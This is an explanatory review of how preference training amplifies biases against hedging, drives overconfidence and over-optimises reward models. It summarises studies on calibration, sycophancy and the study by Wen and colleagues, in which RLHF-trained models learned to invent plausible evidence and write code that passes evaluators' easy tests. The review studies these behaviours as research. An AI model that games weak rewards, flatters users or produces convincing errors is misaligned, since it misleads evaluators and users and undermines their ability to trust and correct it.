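*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to test this. The researchers used GPT-4o to add common hedges and strengtheners to existing answers, choosing phrases in proportion to how often models had used them in Zhou and colleagues' study. People then checked that the results sounded natural. In one task, the judge used a reference answer to mark a single answer as right or wrong. In another, it chose between a correct and an incorrect answer without a reference. The table gives the judge's accuracy before and after the researchers hedged the correct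 answer. For the first task, the figures cover correct answers by GPT-4.

| Judge | Marks a correct answer as correct: plain → hedged | Picks the correct answer over a plain wrong one: plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
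| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

GPT-4o's result in the first task is the most surprising, because the model had the right answer for comparison and still rejected about a quarter of the correct answers when they contained a hedge. In the second task, strengtheners also lowered accuracy on correct answers somewhat, but less than hedges did. Zhou and colleagues found the same order in a reward model.

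The bias can reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%. Some drop is reasonable, but a developer relying on this judge would have picked the weaker model.

People did not show the same bias on the first task. Nine annotators judged three versions of 100 answers, with three annotators per version. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. They had a reference answer and judged only correctness, whereas raters in RLHF usually have no reference and judge overall quality. Hedges may sway people mainly when they can't tell whether an answer is right.

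Larger judges generally did better, and all five are more than two years old, so current models may be more robust, but some evidence suggests that the wider problem has persisted. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including one related to assertiveness, and found that most of the judges had severe biases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the leading Skywork reward model remained highly susceptible to several of these biases. In the experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three AI judges chose the more sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

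### Artificial hedges and inherited bias

These tests use unnatural text. A person who is unsure usually says which part of an answer is doubtful, and often why. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 540" doesn't include either detail, and a reward model might score a more specific hedge quite differently. Random confidence scores are even less like ordinary writing. Leng and colleagues note that existing preference data generally lack them, so reward models must be extending a pattern they learned from other text.

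EMBER partly answers this objection because it used a variety of common phrases, which people edited, but it tested judges rather than dedicated reward models. A stronger test would take answers in which models had hedged unprompted and remove the hedges from some of them, keeping everything else the same. Until someone runs that test, the 22.6-point loss is best read as the effect of putting a stock phrase in front of a one-line answer, and it may not apply to a paragraph that mentions one uncertain date.

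A more serious objection is that the bias may not come from the raters. Developers build a reward model from a language model, which already has tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

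Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both base models. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In further runs, reward models needed roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome it, and a model built on Qwen remained different even then. If a bias against hedging comes from the base model in the same way, a modest set of unbiased labels would not remove it.

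*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) suggests instead that training introduced most of the bias. It studied how adding a short prefix to the input shifts a model's preferences. Different base models began with distinct preferences, but their reward models behaved alike after training on the same data. Neither study looked at hedging, and the influence of the base model may differ from one feature to another.

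The results from Fein and colleagues allow a more direct comparison, because the Skywork and AllenAI models were both built on Llama 3.1 8B but trained differently. On PlausibleQA, the Skywork model scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one only 8% of the time, compared with 63% for AllenAI's, so training evidently made a large difference there. However, all five models penalised hedging on average, which could mean that their training data share a bias or that their base models do.

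An experiment could test whether the penalty on hedged answers comes from the raters or the base model. It would train several reward models from the same base on the same comparisons, with the labels adjusted so that hedged answers win slightly less than half the time, exactly half, or slightly more. If the penalty remained when hedged answers won half the time and were no worse than the others, it would come from the base model. The source affects the choice of remedy, because better labels can remove a bias that raters introduced but may be slow to override an inherited one. It matters less for training the policy, which uses the reward model's scores in either case.

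## How does a single round of training enlarge a small bias?

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit because it multiplies odds. Suppose plain and hedged answers are equally good apart from the hedge, and the reward model scores plain ones higher by a fixed gap. The ideal solution of the RLHF objective then gives

new odds of a plain answer = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

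The odds here are the probability of answering plainly, in whatever words, divided by the probability of hedging.

If raters choose the plain answer 55 times in 100, the reward gap is ln(55/45), so training multiplies the odds of a plain answer by (55/45)^β. When β is 10 (a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1), that factor is about 7.4. A model that answered plainly half the time before training (odds of 1 to 1) then does so 88% of the time (odds of 7.4 to 1).

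*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same rule and reports that developers typically set the coefficient between 0.01 and 0.1. This raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one of two answers, and with a coefficient of 0.1 the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.01, even a 55 to 45 split would become odds of more than 500 million to 1.

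Training reproduces the raters' split exactly only in a special case, when β (the weight on the KL penalty) is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*). Without any KL penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time.

Exaggerating the majority's preference is often useful. When raters disagree because of random error, it works like a majority vote, as Slocum and colleagues point out. If 55% of raters pick the better answer and the rest are careless, a model that gives the better answer 88% of the time improves on one that gives it 55% of the time. But the formula depends only on the size of the split, so a shared dislike of hedges grows by the same factor as a well-founded preference.

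### The scale of the rewards

Only the product of β and the reward gap affects the result, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The factor of 7.4 assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' win rates, and many reward models don't. The one that Zhou and colleagues examined scored plain openings 5.9 points above hedges. With a gap that large, a β of 1 would multiply the odds by about 360. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the general point that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine what training aims for. The KL coefficient alone is therefore not enough to predict how much training will change a habit.

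The penalty also does little to protect a habit like hedging, because changing it requires only a small KL divergence. Going from 50% plain answers to 88% produces a divergence of 0.33 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. When β is 10, the penalty for this change lowers the objective by 0.033, while the extra plain answers raise the average reward by 0.077. Even removing every hedge would produce a divergence of only 0.69 nats, compared with about 6 for picking the best of 1,000 answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour with little KL divergence.

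### Plain answers become less reliable

How much this matters depends on which answers lose their hedges. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, stating 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones plainly and hedging the rest. Its plain answers would be right 75% of the time and its hedged answers 33% of the time, so the hedges would be useful to a reader.

Training with the factor of 7.4 raises the odds of plain wording among right answers from 4 to about 30, a share of 97%. Among wrong answers, the odds rise from 0.67 to about 5, a share of 83%.

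| Out of 100 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right and plain | 48 | 58 |
| Right and hedged | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong and plain | 16 | 33 |
| Wrong and hedged | 24 | 7 |
| Share of plain answers that are right | 75% | 64% |

The model's accuracy is still 60%, but the number of errors it states as plain fact has more than doubled. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by wording alone falls from 0.70 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. A stronger push makes this worse, and when β is 20, plain answers are right only 60.5% of the time. That is barely above the model's overall accuracy, so plain wording is almost uninformative.

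After training, the model can still distinguish answers that are likely to be wrong. The odds of plain wording are six times as high for right answers as for wrong ones, the same ratio as before training. Hedges are even a slightly better warning than before, since 77% of hedged answers are now wrong, up from 67%, but there are too few of them to help much.

A reward for correctness would not stop training from removing hedges. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, with or without a hedge, both versions receive the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't affect which one training favors. On questions that the model sometimes gets right, the reward would raise its accuracy, but training would still remove the hedges from the remaining errors.

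For plain wording to indicate a right answer, the reward model would have to score plain wording higher on right answers and hedged wording higher on wrong ones. If it did so with a gap of the same size, the same training would make plain answers right 95% of the time. The problem is therefore that the reward model also favors plain wording on wrong answers, not that training amplifies the gap.

### When a behaviour becomes more common

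The example assumes that the reward gap is the same for every answer. Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when rewards vary. They wrote their theory for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but their main theorem applies to any measurable feature g of an answer.

The average of g after training equals the starting model's average of g × exp(β × reward), divided by Z, the starting model's average of exp(β × reward). Subtracting the old average of g gives

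change in average g = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance runs over answers from the starting model. It is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have larger exponential weights. When g is simply present or absent, as with plain wording, the formula becomes

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of answers with the feature, m₁ is their average exponential weight, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. The feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

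The term p × (1 − p) is largest when p is one half and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Shapira and colleagues note that a model that is highly confident in its answer, whatever the user believes, will therefore hardly change. In the worked example, plain wording rose by 17 points among right answers, where it was already common, but by 43 points among wrong ones.

When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward. Whether the feature becomes more or less common then depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of answers with the feature minus the average reward of answers without it.

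### From raters' choices to the mean reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace this gap back to the raters with the mixed-pair bias statistic. For hedging, a mixed pair would be one plain answer and one hedged answer to the same prompt. The statistic is the average, over such pairs, of the log odds that raters prefer the plain answer. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model learns them perfectly, the mean reward gap equals this average. If raters prefer the plain answer 55 to 45 on every pair, the gap is 0.2, as before.

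Average log odds can favor hedged answers even when plain answers win most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten plain answers beat a hedged one 60% of the time, while the tenth contains a glaring error and loses 99% of the time. Plain answers then win 54% of comparisons, close to the split that Zhou and colleagues reported. But the average log odds of a plain answer winning are about −0.09, because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many slight wins. Very gentle training would therefore make hedging slightly more common.

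Stronger training has the opposite effect. When β is 10, the answers with glaring errors almost disappear, and the odds of the other plain answers rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or 58. A model that began with 50% plain answers would end with 98% plain answers. If every plain answer were equally likely to win, the same overall win rate would raise the share to only 84%. So a win rate averaged over a whole dataset can understate the effect of training as well as overstate it.

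Rare high rewards can also reverse the direction of the change, as Shapira and colleagues show with a simple construction. In a version about hedging, every plain answer might earn a reward of 1 and every hedged answer 0, except for one hedged answer in a hundred that earns 5, perhaps because it explains exactly what is uncertain and why. Plain answers have the higher average reward. If the model starts with an even split, training with a β of 1 raises the share of plain answers to 52%. But a β of 2 makes 97% of answers hedged, because exp(10) is so large that the rare excellent answers outweigh all the others. So if raters dislike routine hedges but greatly admire a few careful ones, gentle and strong training could push the model in opposite directions.

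The link from raters to rewards is also less secure when the raters' choices don't fit Bradley-Terry. In that case, the mean reward gap is at least

B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

where B is the mixed-pair statistic, ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted win rates on mixed pairs, and all true and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. For a slight bias this guarantee is weak. If B is 0.2 and win rates lie between 20% and 80%, it only holds when the average error is below about 3 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues also construct four answers with preferences that run in a circle, for which B is about 0.32 and the mean reward gap is slightly negative.

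### Best-of-N sampling

A similar result holds for best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers:

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. This formula describes the procedure exactly, unlike the one for reinforcement learning. It depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, so the scale of the rewards doesn't matter.

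The effect of a small gap depends on how much the answers vary in other ways. If half the model's answers are plain and answers differ only in the hedge, best-of-4 returns a hedged answer only when all four contain one, which happens 1 time in 16. If other differences in reward instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the gap for plain wording is 0.2, even best-of-64 raises the share of plain answers only from 50% to about 62%. In the ideal solution for reinforcement learning, this variation does not reduce the gap's effect, because it affects plain and hedged answers equally and cancels out.

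### Experiments on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested their predictions on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

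The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar across all three reward models, including the larger ones. A reward model can therefore encourage sycophancy on many questions while discouraging it overall.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a different model that had not yet gone through RLHF. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. The same model was also more sycophantic after RLHF with PPO than before.

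This is good evidence that the average gap predicts which answers a reward model will select. The link to the raters is untested, because the researchers did not measure the raters' bias and used the same reward model to sort the prompts and choose the answers. The PPO result comes from one pair of models.

Differences in hedging may also have contributed to the gap. The researchers told the model to support the user's view and "not acknowledge that the stance could be wrong" when writing agreeing answers, but to put accuracy first when writing corrections. They point out that the reward models may have favoured a more assertive style with fewer hedges, rather than agreement itself.

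The covariance theorem and the best-of-N formula apply unchanged to hedging. So does the argument about mixed pairs, which only requires that answers fall into two groups. The experimental results apply less directly. Fein and colleagues showed that reward models penalise a stock hedge on short answers, and the theory implies that optimising against those scores would remove such hedges. We can only infer how large the score gap is for hedges that models write unprompted, and how often it reverses.

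Harm is also harder to measure for hedging than for agreement. Agreeing with a false belief is always a mistake, but an unhedged answer may be right, so the relevant g is an answer that is both unhedged and wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive a corrected reward that stops agreement from increasing, and the same algebra would work for this g if someone could detect such answers reliably.

### Errors in the reward model

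All of this concerns a reward model that accurately reflects its raters. Training can also go wrong because the reward model makes its own mistakes. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this effect in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its "gold" scores counted as the truth and supplied 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons, then optimised answers against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept improving. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed

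gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level when d is twice as large, which means four times the KL divergence. With more comparisons or a larger proxy, the gold score generally rose further.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the proxy's behaviour on unfamiliar answers. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops improving answers. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, and both follow normal distributions, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real, but the gold score still rises.

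One form of Goodhart's law involves a feature that goes along with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, a reward model might penalise hedges because hedged answers are wrong more often, but deleting a hedge doesn't correct the error.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same type of curve also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, and the presence of a hedge is also a very simple feature.

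In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the measurements with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-N sampling could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. They conclude that developers should let the policy move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the dataset's size grows. The pattern was much the same when random noise changed a third of the labels.

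### Reward-model error and rater bias

Collecting more comparisons and stopping training earlier help against reward-model error, but they don't cure rater bias. In these experiments the gold model defines what is good. If it scored hedged answers lower, a policy that stopped hedging would earn a higher gold score, and the researchers would count this as success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between labels and what people intend is a separate source of over-optimisation that their experiments can't capture.

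Xiao and colleagues likewise show that training can exaggerate a majority preference even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Tuned models also give very similar answers to the same prompt, and *Verbalized Sampling* attributes much of this similarity to raters' preference for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that a perfectly estimated reward can preserve that preference and that the effect persists as the dataset grows.

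Fresh human judgements can help tell the two problems apart. The preference for technical jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied is a reward-model error, because the reward models favoured jargon while most people disliked it. The penalty for hedging probably combines both problems, because it seems much larger in reward models than among raters. Giving Fein and colleagues' test to people who can't look anything up would show how much of the reward models' penalty they share.

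Rater bias is harder for a developer to notice than reward-model error, because the usual check is to ask raters whether the new model is better. Their approval eventually falls when a policy exploits reward-model error, but it rises when the policy exploits their own bias. In the worked example, raters with a 55 to 45 preference for plain wording would choose the trained model's answer over the original's about 51.4% of the time. The developer would record a small improvement, even though the trained model states errors as plain fact twice as often as the original.

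## Are models more overconfident after preference training, and is that training the cause?

Preference training makes models overconfident in at least one measurable way, by making the probabilities they assign to their answers too extreme. The best evidence comes from a comparison in which only the preference stage changed. Preference training has a smaller and less certain effect on the confidence that models state in words or numbers, and other parts of training also encourage models to guess without warning the reader.

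### Answer probabilities become too extreme

The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The base model was well calibrated, but it became less so after RLHF. Both versions did equally well on average on the report's multiple-choice exam questions, so the tuned model had probably not lost knowledge. However, OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, and the tuning may have included more than preference training.

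The ideal solution from the previous section suggests how this could happen. Suppose that on some set of questions a base model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and A is right on 70% of the questions. If the reward model scores A higher by just 0.2, perhaps because A looks more familiar, training with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 (a β of 10, since β here is the inverse of the coefficient) multiplies the odds of A by exp(2), or about 7.4. This raises the probability of A to about 95%. A is still the model's most likely answer and is still right on 70% of the questions, so the model's confidence is now about 25 points too high.

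In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of preference training more cleanly by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version that had also gone through DPO. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and grouped those with the same meaning. The share of answers in the largest group was the model's confidence, so a model that answered "Paris" in 35 of 50 samples had 70% confidence. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

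In their explanation, ordinary training on text should correct overconfidence because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. If a model has 70% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time, it can lower its loss by giving those answers less probability. Training should produce such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same loss, but RLHF and DPO don't, so nothing in their objectives corrects overconfidence.

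The theory allows for good calibration after preference training but gives no reason to expect it. In more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. Many tuned models were not well calibrated, and most of those were overconfident. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the four methods it compared.

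### Stated confidence rises a little

If a model's answer probabilities are unreliable, a user could instead ask the model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration* with ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. To estimate a model's answer probabilities, they sampled ten answers and counted how many agreed. They also prompted the model to write down a probability, either for a single guess or for each of four guesses. When there were four, they used the guess with the highest stated probability.

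The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4.

| Questions | Agreement among ten answers | Written probability, one guess | Written probability, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

ChatGPT showed a similar pattern. Temperature scaling didn't close the gap for GPT-4. On the science questions, it reduced the error to 0.165 when confidence was measured by agreement among answers, and to 0.084 when the model gave one guess with a written probability.

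These results are compatible with OpenAI's. The GPT-4 curves show that tuning made the model's answer probabilities less well calibrated, and Tian and colleagues report that RLHF generally did the same to Llama 2 70B. They also found that written confidence is often better calibrated than the tuned model's answer probabilities. A tuned model evidently keeps some information about which answers are doubtful and can use it when asked to state its confidence as a number, even if it gives the same answer almost every time. But the researchers didn't measure written confidence before RLHF, so their results don't show whether RLHF worsened it too.

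Asking a model to state its confidence doesn't always help. Claude 1's written probabilities for a single guess were worse than its answer probabilities on two of the three question sets, and the benefit for Llama 2 was inconsistent. Terranova and colleagues found that written percentages were the worst calibrated, the opposite of the ranking Tian and colleagues found. Terranova and colleagues tested mostly smaller models and read probabilities directly from the model instead of sampling answers, and either difference could explain the conflict.

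Leng and colleagues compared the confidence that models stated in writing before and after preference training. They took versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that developers had fine-tuned on example answers, and trained each with ordinary PPO on 20,480 prompts, none of which asked for a confidence score. They tested the models on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

They conclude that PPO worsened calibration, but their main results are mixed. For Llama, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of the 12 comparisons. For Mistral, it rose in most of them, usually by less than 0.02. In a separate comparison of Mistral before and after DPO, ECE rose in six cases and fell in six.

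Changes in accuracy explain much of this. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives the average confidence, shown in the last column below. The figures are for Llama with step-by-step reasoning, before and after PPO.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.8% → 73.9% | 0.437 → 0.257 | 98.5% → 99.6% |
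| SciQ (science) | 85.6% → 87.9% | 0.094 → 0.086 | 95.0% → 96.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.0% → 73.6% | 0.193 → 0.177 | 90.3% → 91.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% → 41.1% | 0.444 → 0.473 | 86.1% → 88.4% |
| Object counting | 54.0% → 63.4% | 0.455 → 0.365 | 99.5% → 99.9% |
| Professional knowledge | 42.4% → 46.4% | 0.464 → 0.431 | 88.9% → 89.4% |

By this calculation, PPO raised Llama's average confidence in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.2 and 2.3 points, and DPO raised Mistral's in ten of 12. Leng and colleagues are right that preference training raises stated confidence, and their charts for CommonsenseQA show the scores bunching near the top of the scale after training. But the models were already close to the maximum before training, and Llama's accuracy usually rose more than its confidence.

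The lower ECE doesn't mean that Llama became better at recognising its mistakes. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.68 across the models before and after PPO, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Wrong answers become more convincing

A model can also mislead people without stating any confidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to detect on reading comprehension and programming tasks.

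For the reading task, a version of Llama 2 7B had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO in two separate runs. One used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. The other used a reward model trained on how people with no time limit judged similar arguments.

Wen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B to solve algorithmic programming problems. They didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators and higher than the 0.49 between actual correctness and the verdicts.

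The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students with Python experience to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and access to the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
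|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the errors were. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

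The readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so inattention alone doesn't explain the extra errors. Depending on the run, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors with the trained model, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result.

The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original sometimes switched partway from defending one option to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

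This had little to do with hedges. In the paper's examples, arguments from both versions open with "I think Answer A is right" or the same phrase about B. Only the rest of the argument becomes more persuasive, so counting hedges would have missed the change.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The models therefore seem to have learned to persuade because of flaws in the usual reward, rather than because of reinforcement learning in general.

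The time limits made the task hard, because a typical passage had about 5,000 tokens and nobody can read that much carefully in three minutes. People with more time might have caught many of the errors. But ordinary raters also work quickly, so the limit is realistic for training, even if a careful user would be in less danger than the results suggest.

The rewards may also have been unusually easy to exploit. The programming task gave full reward for passing two easy tests, whereas a developer with a complete set of tests would use all of them. For the reading task, the paper's summary of its training data lists the question, options, answer and argument as inputs to the task-specific reward model, but not the passage. If the reward model wasn't given the passage, it couldn't detect invented quotations. The researchers note that they studied only two kinds of task, didn't vary the evaluators'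 skill, and asked only for judgements of right or wrong. Their experiment is good evidence that training against weak judgement can produce more convincing errors, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a commercial model.

### How recent models word their errors

Recent open models still state most of their errors without a warning. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The models answered each question twice, once in full and once without the detail that identified its subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompts didn't ask the models to state their confidence, so any hedging was spontaneous.

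Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. Only 2.1% of all wrong answers used assertive words such as "definitely". The other 73.2% were plain statements or had mild qualifiers such as "likely" and "generally", which the researchers didn't count as hedges. This matches the earlier finding that models sound overconfident mainly by not expressing doubt.

Models hedged more often when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers compared with 11.1% of right ones. A hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an unhedged one. But wording only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

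When the question lacked its subject, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong guesses, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated which subject the model had assumed.

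These figures depend on difficult judgements. The two raters agreed only moderately about hedging at first (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement), then reread the definitions and scored the answers again. Sadi and colleagues also corrected 247 labels after finding that both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. They used the lowest reasoning setting, or none, and asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. They tested no proprietary models.

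Gemma may have improved between versions. Gemma 3 left 80.9% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Gemma 4 left 60.8%. Gemma 4 also made fewer errors, particularly on the incomplete questions. But this is only one pair of models, and they differ in size, so the comparison can't show what caused the change. The other three models left between 71.3% and 82.5% of their wrong answers unhedged.

Written probabilities can also be far off. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on labelling text. Their expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.33 and 0.27, respectively, on a humour dataset, and 0.62 and 0.45 on one part of an emotion dataset. A simple correction fitted to labelled examples reduced all four errors to about 0.03 or less.

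This correction fixed the average confidence but did little to show which labels to trust. On the humour dataset, the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) was still about 0.23 after correction, only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would score by always writing 50%. Humour and emotion are partly matters of taste, so these errors may not generalise well to factual questions.

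Differences in calibration between model generations can be much larger than the changes from a single training stage. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. But Nakkiran and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly, so a larger model is not necessarily better calibrated.

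### Which comparisons isolate preference training

Showing that preference training causes overconfidence requires testing the same model immediately before and after that training, which several well-known comparisons don't do.

| Comparison | What differs | What it measures | Isolates preference training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, base and tuned | All later training, mostly undisclosed | Answer probabilities | Not clearly |
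| Llama 2 70B in Tian and colleagues | Base and chat versions | Answer probabilities | No |
| Mistral 7B in Nakkiran and colleagues | DPO | Agreement among sampled answers | Yes |
| Llama 3 and Mistral in Leng and colleagues | PPO or DPO | Written scores | Yes |
| Reading and programming in Wen and colleagues | PPO | Evaluators' judgements | Yes |
| Training stages in Zhou and colleagues | Several versions of each model | Hedges and strengtheners | No |
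| Five models in Sadi and colleagues | No earlier version to compare | Unprompted hedges | No |

The causal evidence is therefore weakest for the confidence users see most often, in the wording a model uses when nobody asks how sure it is. A causal link is still likely, because reward models give hedged answers lower scores and training favours whatever scores well. An easy direct test would be to count the hedges in public models' answers from before and after DPO, separately for right and wrong answers.

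### Other causes of overconfidence

Some errors begin in pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) relate writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them. They consider a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the language model as a classifier that accepts every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. They prove that the model produces errors at a rate at least twice its error rate on this test, apart from small correction terms.

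Arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model can still be well calibrated, because it can spread its probability over many dates. But each answer contains just one date, so the reader can't see that the model also gave probability to others.
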